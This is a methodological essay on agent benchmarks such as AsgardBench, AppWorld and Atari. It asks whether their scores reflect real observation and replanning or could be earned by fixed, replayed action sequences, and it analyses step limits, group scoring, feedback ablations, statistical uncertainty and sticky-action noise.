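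Mugs that start full are harder to cover. The agent can try DRINK immediately after picking up the mug, which works if there is coffee and fails harmlessly if there isn't. This brings the list to 39 commands, the soft limit for a clean, empty mug. But the direct solution for a full mug takes only 20 commands, so the soft limit is 30 and the hard limit is 40. The agent would reach the soft limit just after turning off the tap for the second time, with the mug still in the sink. It might qualify for the extension to the hard limit, because its next nine commands involve the counter and the cabinet, which it hasn't touched recently, but exactly when the program checks is unclear from the published description.

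By the same reasoning, if another task's direct solution has $n$ commands and unnecessary washing adds $k$, the list fits the soft limit when $k \le n/2$ and the hard limit when $k \le n$. This ignores the minimum limits of 15 and 20 steps. Longer tasks therefore leave more room for washing things that are already clean. Washing a plate adds about twelve commands: two to fetch it, eight to wash it and two to put down the sponge.

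| Task, with a clean dish and a clear sink | Direct solution | Soft limit | Hard limit | Always washing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coffee, mug empty | 26 | 39 | 52 | 38 |
| Toast on a plate | 16 | 24 | 32 | 28 |
| Apple slice on a plate | 10 | 15 | 20 | 22 |

An agent that always washes the dish can make coffee within the soft limit, needs the extension for toast, and fails to serve the apple slice. So the step limit does prevent this strategy from passing the slicing tasks, which make up a quarter of the benchmark, though perhaps only because washing takes so many commands. The prompt tells the agent to use the sponge, but in AI2-THOR a running tap is enough to clean a dirty bowl. If AsgardBench keeps this behaviour for plates, an agent could rinse the plate in six commands and serve the apple in 16, which is below the hard limit.

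The contents of the sink are a better obstacle to fixed lists. If there is a potato in the sink, the tap won't run, and an agent that always washes is stuck. A list can guard against this by always moving the potato to the counter, wherever it starts. This takes four commands: FIND Potato, PICKUP Potato, FIND CounterTop, PUT CounterTop. But AsgardBench's kitchens can contain at least six kinds of food, and moving six takes 24 commands. With a clean, empty mug and a clear sink, the list would then have 62 commands, ten more than the hard limit. Moving bottles and salt shakers would add to the total.

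$F$ for the coffee task therefore depends mainly on how many of its nine instances have a blocked sink and how many different objects block it. The published table of tasks doesn't give these numbers. Running the always-wash list in the simulator would show which of the nine instances it passes.

Designers could exclude such lists by tightening the step limit, but this would also penalize agents that observe carefully and make one mistake. Tupini and colleagues chose their limits by examining how agents behaved, and wanted to leave room for recovery from errors. A limit equal to the length of the solver's solution would leave no steps for washing a clean mug, but it would also fail an agent that once put the sponge in the wrong place.

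A better method is to make the unnecessary action harmful. Smith and Weld note that contingency planning makes most sense when sensing takes little effort and acting takes a lot or is dangerous. In the bomb puzzle, the clogged toilet adds to the effort of acting. A kitchen task could include a mug that holds the last of the coffee. An agent that washed the mug before looking inside would pour away the coffee it was supposed to drink, and a generous step limit would not help it recover.

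### Looking once, or not at all

If the first image reveals every fact that matters, an agent can look once, choose the right list of actions and ignore the camera for the rest of the episode. $L$ then equals $C$, however many branches the task contains. This isn't replay, because the agent uses what it sees to choose the list, but the task doesn't test whether the agent notices something unexpected halfway through.

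In AsgardBench, an agent's first command is FIND Mug, and by the time that command finishes, the agent has seen any dirt on the mug. It may not see what is in the sink until it gets there, so the sink is the more useful branch for testing whether agents revise a plan during execution.

An agent that recognises a published kitchen and replays a stored solution is also following a one-look policy. So if every kitchen in a fixed test set has a different first image, $L$ on that set is 100% and $C - L$ is zero. $C - L$ is useful only if it is calculated over the generator's whole distribution, in which many kitchens share the same first view, or if the evaluator tests on held-out instances.

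An agent can also learn about the scene without seeing it, because AsgardBench reports whether each command succeeded, and some commands succeed only in certain conditions. In a sample prompt from Tupini and colleagues, an agent tries to drink from a mug, fails, and reasons that the mug is probably empty, though it also checks the image. An agent with no images could draw the same conclusion. The rules also forbid putting food on a dirty plate, so an agent holding a slice of toast could try to put it on the plate, and wash the plate only if that failed. If the tap wouldn't turn on, the agent could face the sink and try to pick up each kind of food in turn.

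Trial and error of this kind is closed-loop behaviour, because the agent's next action depends on what happened before. Its best score, $B$, lies between $F$ and $C$, since a closed-loop policy may use success signals along with other information. $B$ can be higher or lower than $L$, depending on whether one image or a series of failures reveals more. A high $B$ is fine for a benchmark of adaptation in general, but AsgardBench is meant to test whether agents adapt to what they see, so every point an agent can earn from failed commands alone weakens the evidence of visual adaptation. The limit of ten failed commands in a row hardly restricts an agent that needs only one failure to detect a dirty plate.

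### Learned rules and planning

Even a task that requires constant observation doesn't require planning, if planning means working out what to do from knowledge of how actions affect the world. Dean and colleagues define an adaptive policy as a function that gives the next item to pack for every combination of available items and remaining capacity. One could compute that function in advance and store it as a table. An agent that looks up each move in the table would score as well as one that reasons about it, and both could reach $C$.

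A task can have too many branches for an agent to store a separate list of actions for each, yet still be solvable with a short rule. Dean and colleagues construct a knapsack problem with two types of item in which the decision tree for the best policy has at least $\binom{n}{n/2}$ end points, or 184,756 for 20 items. But while both types last, the policy is just to pack a type A item if the remaining capacity is odd and a type B item if it is even. The snowy city also needs only one rule.

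The coffee task has few rules: drink if the mug is full, brew if it is clean and empty, wash it if it is dirty and empty, and move any food out of the sink before washing. These rules probably account for most of the differences among the 92 coffee instances in Tupini and colleagues' tree diagram. A model could learn them from examples and still not be able to work out what to do if, for example, the coffee machine is broken.

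Branches rule out a single fixed sequence only if no such sequence can pass all of them. Even then, an agent could pass by following conditional rules it learned earlier instead of planning. To test for planning, an evaluator would need combinations of conditions that the agent did not see in training.

### Scoring by group

When a benchmark reports the share of instances an agent solves, a fixed list of actions gets credit for every instance it happens to fit. Some benchmarks remove this credit by scoring the variants of a task template as a group and passing an agent only if it solves every one. In the kitchen with four equally likely combinations of mug and sink, a list that fits only one combination scores 25% on average when instances are scored separately and 0% when they are scored as a group. A fixed list can pass a group only if it is a conformant plan, meaning that it works for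 every variant. An agent that always washes the mug would therefore still pass if its list is conformant.

Group scoring also lowers the scores of agents that are merely unreliable. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of solving each of four variants, its chance of passing the whole group is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. Its failures may be unrelated to the branches, such as occasionally misreading an image or mistyping a command.

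The group score also depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose each template has four variants and an agent solves 80% of all instances. If it fails every variant of 20% of the templates and solves the rest, its group score is 80%. If each failure falls in a different template, 80% of the templates contain a failure and its group score is only 20%. For an average score $q$ and groups of $r$ variants, the group score lies between $1 - r(1-q)$, or zero if that is negative, and $q$. A group score is therefore hard to interpret without the average score.

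AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon, Spotify and Gmail, reports both. According to *Position* (2026), it has 750 tasks derived from 250 scenarios. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario as a task template, with an instruction such as to buy a shirt of a given colour and size. A generator program fills in the blanks, chooses the user and modifies the apps' databases. *Task goal completion* is the percentage of tasks the agent solves, and *scenario goal completion* is the percentage of scenarios in which it solves every task.

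On the original AppWorld tasks, Chen and colleagues found that an agent using GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of tasks and 70.6% of scenarios. If its successes had been independent across tasks, it would have completed about 62% of scenarios. The higher figure suggests that failures cluster, as they would if some scenarios were harder than others. But the percentages correspond to only 34 scenarios, so the difference is about three scenarios.

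AppWorld-UL, Chen and colleagues' extension of the benchmark, adds tasks in which the agent must also consult a simulated user. For example, the user may have asked for a size that is out of stock, and the agent must discover this and ask what to do. A task counts as solved only if the agent also asked the necessary questions. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, solved 48.6% of tasks and 30.2% of scenarios. On the tasks with an impossible request, it solved 61.8% of tasks and 44.1% of scenarios. If its successes on the variants of a scenario were independent, it would have solved only about 24% of these scenarios. The clustering is much clearer here, as the agent tended either to solve all the variants of a scenario or to fail several of them.

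Chen and colleagues also ran the GPT-5.5 agent with a simulated user who refused to reveal anything, so the agent had to guess what the user wanted. It completed 12.8% of tasks but only 2.3% of scenarios, because few guesses were right for every variant of a scenario. Group scoring is meant to remove credit for guesses that are right for only some variants.

A low group score is still weak evidence of replay. On tasks with ambiguous instructions, an agent using DeepSeek v4 Pro solved 25.5% of tasks but completed none of the 34 scenarios, each of which had three tasks. A fixed list of actions that fits one variant in four would score almost the same on both measures. But this agent wrote code in a loop, read the results and could send questions to the user, so it was not following a fixed list. If its successes were independent at that rate, it would be expected to complete fewer than one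 scenario.

Some of the differences between AppWorld's variants, such as the colour of the shirt, are given in the instruction, so an agent can handle them without observing the environment. Completing a scenario therefore shows consistency across variants, but how much adaptation it shows depends on what the generator changed in the databases.

Running the same task several times can help show whether an agent fails because it misses a branch or because it is unreliable. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) reports the percentage of AppWorld tasks that an agent solves in multiple runs, alongside the scores by task and by scenario. The same approach would suit AsgardBench, where Tupini and colleagues found that scores varied between runs even with the models' randomness setting at zero. An agent that makes toast correctly whenever the plate is clean and fails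 every time it is dirty is missing the branch, while one that gets mixed results with the same plate in the same kitchen is unreliable.

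## What the agent is shown and told, and how agents score

A branch tests observation only if the agent can learn which version of the scene it is in only by observing. An instruction can reveal the version, as ALFRED's "Rinse off a mug" does, and so can a prompt that lists a plate as dirty or an error message that the plate needs washing. Two benchmarks with identical kitchens can therefore test different abilities, depending on the text the agent receives with the images.

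### One turn in AsgardBench

At each turn, Tupini and colleagues send the model a new prompt. It contains the instruction, the names of the objects in the scene, the available actions, the rules of the kitchen and three worked examples. It also contains a numbered history of the actions the agent has tried, each marked as a success or a failure, and the model's plan from the previous turn. The prompt does not describe the condition of the plate or the mug, although a failed action can reveal it.

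The model also gets two colour images, each 1,024 pixels square, showing the scene before and after its last action. AI2-THOR draws a held object floating at the bottom of the image, where it can look as if it is resting on the counter, so Tupini and colleagues add a translucent hand whenever the agent is holding something.

Each turn, the model outputs its reasoning, a list of things to remember, a plan covering every remaining step, and its next action. The simulator carries out only the first step of the plan before the next turn begins. For example, if the image after FIND Mug shows a dirty mug, the model should rewrite a plan that went straight to the coffee machine.

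This arrangement gives the model a chance to revise its plan at every step. The prompt strongly encourages revision by instructing the model to list what it sees in the current image, including whether things are clean or dirty, then check what it is holding and compare the old plan with the new image. In their post introducing the benchmark, Tupini and colleagues go too far when they write that the arrangement "prevents the agent from scripting everything upfront", because a model could write its whole script on the first turn and then return the same list on every later turn, removing the top line each time.

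A good score on AsgardBench therefore shows that a model can adapt when it is given a checklist reminding it to. Tupini and colleagues report no results without the checklist, so it is unclear how often the same models would notice a dirty plate if they weren't asked to look.

### Taking away the images and the feedback

In March 2026, Tupini and colleagues published scores for nine vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They varied both the images and the feedback. With *simple* feedback, the baseline, the history marks each action as a success or a failure. With no feedback, it lists only the actions. With *detailed* feedback, each failure comes with a reason, for example that the mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it. The table gives the percentage of the 108 instances that each model solved. A dash marks a condition that Tupini and colleagues skipped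 to save money.

| Model | Images, no feedback | Images, simple | Images, detailed | Text only, no feedback | Text only, simple | Text only, detailed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.5 | – | – | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72.5 | – | – | 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 71.3 | – | – | 25.0 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
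| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.2 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.5% of the instances with images and 36.1% without. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell further, from 71.3% to 25.0%. Agents received the same feedback about failed commands in both conditions, so the difference is what the images added to that feedback. Images more than doubled the score for seven of the nine models. The other two, Mistral-Large-3 and Llama-4 Maverick, scored so low in every condition that their results are weak evidence about vision.

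In the text-only condition with no feedback, an agent learns nothing about the scene except the names of the objects in it. Its later actions depend only on the prompt and on what it has already written, so it is in effect carrying out a fixed action sequence, even though it writes the sequence one turn at a time. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 still solved 14.2% of the instances, or about 15 of the 108. The television and mirror tasks could account for at most six of these. The rest must be kitchens in which an ordinary guess was right, perhaps because the plate was already clean and the sink was clear. So $F$, the best score without looking, is at least about 14% on this test set if an agent can choose its action sequence according to the instruction and the object names.

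Simple feedback raised Kimi-K2.5's text-only score to 21.9%, and detailed feedback raised it to 41.4%. The agent still had no images, so the 27-point total gain came from the trial and error described in the previous section. Most of the gain came from the explanations in the detailed feedback. An agent that learns only that PUT Plate failed has to work out whether the plate is dirty, too far away or out of view, while detailed feedback gives the reason.

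An agent can therefore succeed without images because its usual routine happens to suit the kitchen, or because a failed command reveals which branch it is on. Kimi-K2.5 kept about two thirds of its baseline text-only score when the feedback was removed, which suggests that the first explanation accounts for more of its successes. Tupini and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.5 without feedback, so it is unclear how much of its 36.1% came from habit. A stronger model may be better at drawing conclusions from failures, and its proportions could be quite different.

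The comparison without feedback shows most clearly what vision contributes, because images are then the agent's only source of information about the scene. In that setting, images added 41 points for Kimi-K2.5 and about 19 for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. With detailed feedback, images added only 25 points for Kimi-K2.5, and Qwen3-VL did slightly better without them. Qwen3-VL's text-only score with detailed feedback (38.3%) was also higher than its baseline score with images (32.4%).

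Detailed messages can also hide differences between agents. With detailed feedback, Kimi-K2.5 scored 41.4% without images and GPT-4o scored 41.2% with them. An evaluator who had only those scores might conclude that the models were equally good at responding to images, even though Kimi-K2.5 received none. This supports Tupini and colleagues' decision to report only success or failure at baseline.

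For GPT-4o, however, the explanations raised the score by 18 points with images and by only about 4 without. Tupini and colleagues write that detailed feedback helped every model, but Kimi-K2.5's score with images fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the lack of improvement suggests that most of Kimi-K2.5's remaining failures had some cause other than not knowing why a command had failed.

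### Failures of seeing and failures of replanning

Suppose two agents serve toast on a dirty plate. One mistook the dirt for a shadow, and the other noticed the dirt but kept to its old plan. They get the same score, although the first needs better vision and the second needs to act on what it sees. Some of Tupini and colleagues' other experiments help distinguish these failures.

The clearest evidence about vision comes from removing the translucent hand. Tupini and colleagues changed the prompt to explain that held objects would appear to float, but the kitchen and the necessary commands stayed the same, so any loss must come from the agent misreading the picture. All six models tested scored lower. GLM-4.6V's score fell by about half, from 30.6% to 15.7%. Qwen3-VL fell from 32.4% to 24.1%, and Kimi-K2.5 from 68.8% to 61.4%. GPT-4o and Llama-4 Maverick each lost less than a percentage point.

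In one transcript from this experiment, a model was holding a mug of coffee but described it as being on the dining table and concluded that its hand was empty. Trying to pick up the mug would be sensible given that description, but someone who saw only the commands might wrongly call it a planning error.

Tupini and colleagues also tested eight models without the image from before the last action. They expected the models to do worse, because comparing two images should make it easier to tell whether a command worked. In the text, they report that removing the earlier image consistently reduced performance, but their own table does not bear this out:

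| Model | Two images | Current image only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8 | 8.3 |

With only one image, four models did worse and four did better, including the two strongest. Gemini 3 Pro's 78.7% with one image is the highest score Tupini and colleagues report in any condition. The earlier image may help some middling models, but there is no sign that the best ones need it.

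An agent can also fail by forgetting dirt it has already seen and correctly planned to clean. When it turns from a dirty plate to fetch the sponge, the plate may no longer be in either image. The list of things to remember is meant to carry such facts from one turn to the next. Without it, Kimi-K2.5 fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, but GPT-4o rose from 23.4% to 29.9%, and Mistral-Large-3 and Llama-4 Maverick also improved. One possible explanation is that weaker models write down mistakes and then rely on them in later turns, but Tupini and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

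They also classified the commands that failed. The models almost never wrote a malformed command or named an object that wasn't on the list, so trouble with the format does not explain the low scores. Nearly all failures were valid commands that could not work at that moment. The weaker models often tried to pick up one object while already holding another. Commands involving an object out of view made up a similar share of failures for strong and weak models.

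AsgardBench stops an agent that repeats an action or a short series of actions more than eight times. Weaker models often got stuck in such loops or reached the limit of ten failed commands in a row, whereas stronger models mostly ran out of steps. The way an episode ended doesn't identify the cause, however. An agent may loop because it fails to replan even though the history shows its repeated failures, or because it misreads the same image in the same way each time.

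Tupini and colleagues informally reviewed failed episodes and found visual errors. GPT-4o mistook reflections on a pan for flames and reported that the pan was on fire. GPT-5.2 misidentified something green in its hand as a stool. Tupini and colleagues give no count of such errors, so the share of failures caused by bad vision is unknown.

An evaluator could use the transcripts to estimate how many failures come from misreading the image and how many from failing to replan. Every reply lists what the model sees before it gives a plan, and the simulator records the true state of every object. If the model writes that a dirty plate is clean, it has misread the image, but if it writes that the plate is dirty and puts the toast on it anyway, it has failed to replan. The count would be approximate, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its choice. An evaluator could also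 replace the images with an accurate description of every visible object, and any remaining failures would then have to come from memory or planning. Tupini and colleagues' detailed feedback provides less information than this, because the agent learns what is wrong only after a command has failed.

### How much of a score is chance

Each AsgardBench instance is worth 0.9 percentage points. If the 108 instances are treated as a random sample of the scenes the generator can produce, a score of $q$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/108}$. For Claude Opus 4.5, this is

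$$\sqrt{\frac{0.765 \times 0.235}{108}} \approx 0.041,$$

or about 4 points. The usual 95% range, two standard errors either side, runs from about 68% to 85%. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5 all lie inside it.

The difference between two of these models' scores has a standard error of about 6 points if their results are independent. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 5.2 points and Kimi-K2.5 by 7.7, so neither lead is convincing. Because the models faced the same kitchens, comparing their results instance by instance can reduce the standard error. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 solved twelve instances that GPT-5.2 failed, and GPT-5.2 solved six that Claude Opus 4.5 failed. The lead would then be 5.6 points with a standard error of 3.9, which is still not enough to rank them confidently.

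Scores also vary between runs. Tupini and colleagues ran most models several times and report the median, but they ran GPT-5.2 only once. Taking the median reduces the effect of chance in individual runs, but not the effect of which kitchens are in the test set. The 108 instances are also not fully independent, because a quarter of them are slicing tasks and a model that misunderstands one may well fail many of the others. The uncertainty about how these models would do on household tasks in general is therefore probably larger than 4 points.

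Sampling error is far too small to explain the main finding. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 40 points without images, which is more than six standard errors. The 36-point gap between Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL is also far too large to be chance. But most of the effects of removing the earlier image are small enough to be noise. Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 6.2 points, for example, is about one standard error.

An evaluator would need about 570 instances instead of 108 for the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to equal two standard errors, assuming independent results. The generator could probably produce that many, so the cost of running the models is the bigger obstacle.

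Small samples can also make rankings look more meaningful than they are when every instance is random. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a grid game in which an agent has to collect keys and reach a door while hazards spread and the reliability of its actions changes partway through. The agent sees only the cells around it, and sometimes sees them wrongly. In results from February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro did best on the smallest and largest grids, with 50% and 38%, while Gemini 3 Flash did best on the middle size, with 42%. Different strategies may suit different conditions, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest, but each model played only 50 maps of each size, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro beat the two models tied for second place by a single map.

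### Scores of later models

The AsgardBench leaderboard on Tupini and colleagues' project page still listed the same nine models in April 2026. More recent models might do much better, so the scores are best read as a record of how models performed in early 2026.

*EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, November 2026), a different benchmark, gives some idea of how newer models handle similar tasks. It reports results for twelve models on 307 tasks in simulated indoor and outdoor scenes. The agent sees through a first-person camera, moves by calling navigation tools, and gets information from scripted characters. Some of the facts it needs are scattered around the scene, and in some tasks the instructions change partway through. Gemini-4-Argon completed 67.4% of the tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol 63.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 62.2% and GPT-6 Astra 60.3%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.7 points,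 so the order of these four is uncertain.

The tasks differ from AsgardBench's, and Ji and colleagues kept only those they judged difficult enough, so the fact that these scores are lower than Claude Opus 4.5's on AsgardBench doesn't mean newer models are worse. All four models scored 79.6% on tasks about interpreting instructions and adapting to changes in them, but on tasks about memory and keeping track of state, they ranged from 63.5% for Gemini-4-Argon to 40.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

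Claude Opus 5.5 completed an average of 71.5% of the individual steps in those memory tasks, so it often finished most of a task before failing. A new instruction at least signals to the agent that something has changed, but there may be nothing to prompt it to recall a fact it saw ten minutes earlier.

### Facts that appear only during the task

In AsgardBench, the dirt on the plate is there before the agent acts, and a good enough first image could show it. In AdaPlanBench and Mind2Act World, the agent often cannot learn the fact that determines what it should do at the start, however good its vision is.

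*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) works entirely in text. It gives the agent one of 307 household problems, for example removing the wrinkles from a suit, and asks for a plan. Each problem has a hidden list of constraints. Some concern the world, such as there being no iron at home, and others concern the user, such as a worry about tools that generate high heat. The agent learns about a constraint only by proposing a plan that breaks it.

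Liu and colleagues generate these constraints from the obvious answers. Several models propose plans for the problem, and a program extracts the tools they use. The program then makes those tools unavailable or turns their properties into things the user dislikes. The models plan again under the new restrictions, and the process repeats. At medium difficulty, which the main results use, a problem has about 20 constraints that make tools unavailable and 22 based on the user's dislikes. A model's usual solution will therefore probably violate at least one.

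At each turn, language models judge the plan against the hidden list of constraints, and a simulated user tells the agent which ones it broke. The episode ends when a plan breaks no constraints, when the agent runs out of turns, or when the agent goes two turns in a row breaking only constraints it has broken before. The agent is meant to discover the constraints by trial and error, which is an unwanted workaround in AsgardBench. The test measures how the agent uses the feedback.

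In June 2026, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 67.75%, followed by GPT-5 Mini with 61.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.5%. A final plan counts toward accuracy only if it satisfies every constraint and scores at least 4 out of 5 for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. On constraints alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5, satisfying all of them in its final plan on 91.2% of the problems, compared with 89.6%.

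Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always found a way around the restrictions, but the judges often thought its plan would not work well. A plan that avoids the iron but leaves the suit wrinkled is not much use. Producing poor plans is a different weakness from ignoring feedback, but the headline accuracy combines the two.

A better sign of failure to adapt is how often agents broke a constraint they already knew about. Across the ten models, this happened about 0.8 times per problem and ended 17.9% of episodes early. GPT-5 did it about 0.4 times per problem. Poor vision cannot be the cause, because the simulated user had stated these constraints in plain words. The agent either lost track of a constraint or failed to see that its new plan violated it. Failures to adapt like those in AsgardBench therefore still occur when the agent doesn't have to interpret images.

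In Mind2Act World, Huang and colleagues divide 30 robot tasks into three groups of ten. Memory tasks require decisions based on something the robot saw earlier but involve only easy movements. Execution tasks state exactly what to do but require precision or good timing. In the combined tasks, the result of each action helps determine the next one.

In one combined task, the robot must restore a drawing on a whiteboard by erasing strokes that someone added. If it accidentally erases part of the original, it must redraw that part. An image taken at the start cannot show whether redrawing will be necessary, because that depends on how well the robot erases. In another combined task, the robot adds ingredients to a pot in the order of a recipe it saw earlier, then watches the temperature and switches the stove to its keep-warm setting at the right moment.

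The agents tested are general-purpose models that were not trained on the benchmark. They choose a target position for the gripper, and a motion planner moves the arm. In November 2026, the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 52.7% of the memory episodes, 39.0% of the execution episodes and 12.0% of the combined ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini-4-Argon completed none of the combined episodes.

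Gemini-4-Argon led Ji and colleagues' ranking, where tools handled all the movement, but it solved only 4.3% of the memory tasks in Mind2Act World, where the movements are routine grasping and placing. These results suggest that adaptation is not a single skill, since an agent that can work out what to do next may still be unable to do it through a given set of controls.

GPT-6 Astra also performed unevenly on memory tasks. It found a way around hidden hazards in every episode and matched cards successfully in 93%, but it never succeeded at following a covered object while the covers swapped places or rebuilding a stack of steamer baskets in its original order. The facts it had to remember didn't change in the tasks it did well on, but in those it failed, objects moved and it had to keep updating its memory, as replanning requires.

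Huang and colleagues suggest a reference point for the combined score. If a combined task required one success of each kind, and the two were independent, the expected rate would be the product of the separate rates. For GPT-6 Astra, that is $0.527 \times 0.390$, or about 20.6%, well above the 12.0% it achieved. The comparison looks different when the levels of difficulty are separated:

| Level | Memory | Execution | Product | Combined tasks |
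|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 64.0% | 44.0% | 28.2% | 26.0% |
| Medium | 50.0% | 39.0% | 19.5% | 7.0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 34.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% |

At the easy level, the agent's success rate on the combined tasks was about equal to the product. It fell below the product only at the medium and hard levels, where the combined tasks involve more steps that depend on each other. A workflow with five such steps needs more than one success of each kind, so its success rate would fall quickly even if the agent had no special difficulty responding to outcomes.

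The results also rest on few tasks. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successes on the combined tasks came from one task, in which the robot puts requested items on the correct tray, and the model never completed five of the ten. Huang and colleagues warn that the groups contain different tasks, that the combined tasks take longer, and that a gap between the scores does not by itself prove a failure to connect reasoning with action. To test for that failure directly, an evaluator could keep a task's length and movements the same and change only whether the next step depends on the result of the last one.

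## Checking a benchmark with agents that replay actions or lack key inputs

Besides reading a benchmark's rules, an evaluator can run a fixed list of actions to see whether it passes. More generally, the evaluator can run a *control*, an agent that lacks the ability in question, on the same instances as the other agents and treat its score as the part of the benchmark that does not measure that ability. If a robot with no camera makes coffee in 40% of the kitchens, another robot's score of 45% is weak evidence that it uses its camera. A score of 90% is much stronger evidence, because the control's score leaves 50 points unexplained.

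A high control score proves that agents can earn those points without the ability, but not that other agents lack it, since an observant robot may succeed in the same kitchens. A low control score is harder to interpret, because the task may require the missing ability or the control may be weak. A replaying agent's score is therefore only a minimum for $F$, the best score of any fixed list, and the score of an agent that looks once is only a minimum for $L$. Tupini and colleagues' text-only runs on AsgardBench are controls for vision.

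### The Brute on Atari

Some of the researchers behind the Atari testbed wrote a program called the Brute to exploit the games' single starting state and lack of chance events. As Machado and colleagues describe it, the Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried. Each node is a *history*, the complete sequence of actions and screens since the game began. For every action it has tried from a node, the Brute records the reward and the history that followed.

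After each game, the program works backwards from the last node to the first and updates its estimates:

$$\hat q(h,a) = r + \max_b \hat q(h',b).$$

Here $h$ is a history, $a$ is an action, $r$ is the reward for taking it, and $h'$ is the resulting history. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity. In a deterministic game, one trial of each action is enough to determine its result, so $\hat q(h,a)$ is the best score the Brute has obtained from that point on. In the next game, the Brute follows the best path it has recorded, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better path. It does not generalise, so it treats two histories that differ in one early action as unrelated, even when they lead to identical screens.

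Machado and colleagues let the Brute play five games for 50 million frames each and averaged its score over the last 100 rounds. They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen and was the first program to play a large share of Atari games at a human level. They then repeated the whole experiment with a little noise in the controls.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, noise | DQN, no noise | DQN, noise |
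|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders and lost to it on the other three games. In an earlier comparison under different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

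Freeway can be played well without watching the screen, even though the Brute scored only 1.1 on it. DQN averaged 32.2 in the same deterministic game, so replaying the actions from one of its better rounds would score at least that much without any screen input. The Brute did not find such a sequence in the time it had. An evaluator who wants a strong replay control should therefore record a successful agent instead of searching for a good action sequence from scratch.

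### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues call their noise *sticky actions*. At every frame, the game ignores the agent's choice with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats whatever action it carried out on the previous frame. If $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses and $A_t$ is the one the game carries out, then

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma.\end{cases}$$

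They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. When the agent switches to a new action, the chance that the old one continues for exactly $k$ more frames is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (The paper prints this formula with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped.) The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second.

Such short delays hardly matter to a player who watches the screen, but they add up when an agent replays a recording. If a recording switches actions 20 times, the chance that every switch takes effect immediately is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. On Asterix, the Brute lost more than 95% of its score and DQN lost 11%.

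The Brute also had sticky actions throughout its training, and its histories include the screens. But the sticky actions made nearly every game a new history. Once a delay changes the picture, the program may reach a node it has never visited, where every action has a value of minus infinity and it chooses at random. The collapse therefore shows that storing whole histories stops working under noise, even for a program that records what it sees.

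Noise is a useful test of replay only if it leaves observant agents largely unharmed. Otherwise, a falling score may only mean that the game has become harder. Machado and colleagues chose sticky actions over random ones partly for this reason. In Q\*bert, a single wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid, so replacing an action with a random one can make a careful agent lose a life. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to doing nothing shortly before it lands near the edge, and the previous move will probably have stopped repeating by then.

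Sticky actions also lowered the scores of a third program, which learned from hand-designed features of the screen. It lost 18% of its score on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders. The Brute lost far more, but small drops like these occur without replay, so they are not evidence of memorisation.

### Why random starts were not enough

Before sticky actions, researchers tried to discourage memorisation by varying how games began. Some let a random number of frames pass before the agent took control, and others started each game at a point picked from a recording of a human player. Machado and colleagues warn that "Brute-like methods still perform well" under both schemes, because the game remains deterministic after the start.

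They do not explain the mechanism further, but it follows from how the Brute works. The Brute can store a separate action sequence for each starting state. A game that begins with 0 to 30 idle frames has at most 31 starting states, so the Brute's tree needs up to 31 good paths instead of one. The program can follow the right path as soon as the screen shows which state it started in. Finding all the paths takes longer, but the final score does not necessarily fall. In Freeway, idle frames at the beginning have no effect, so one path is still enough.

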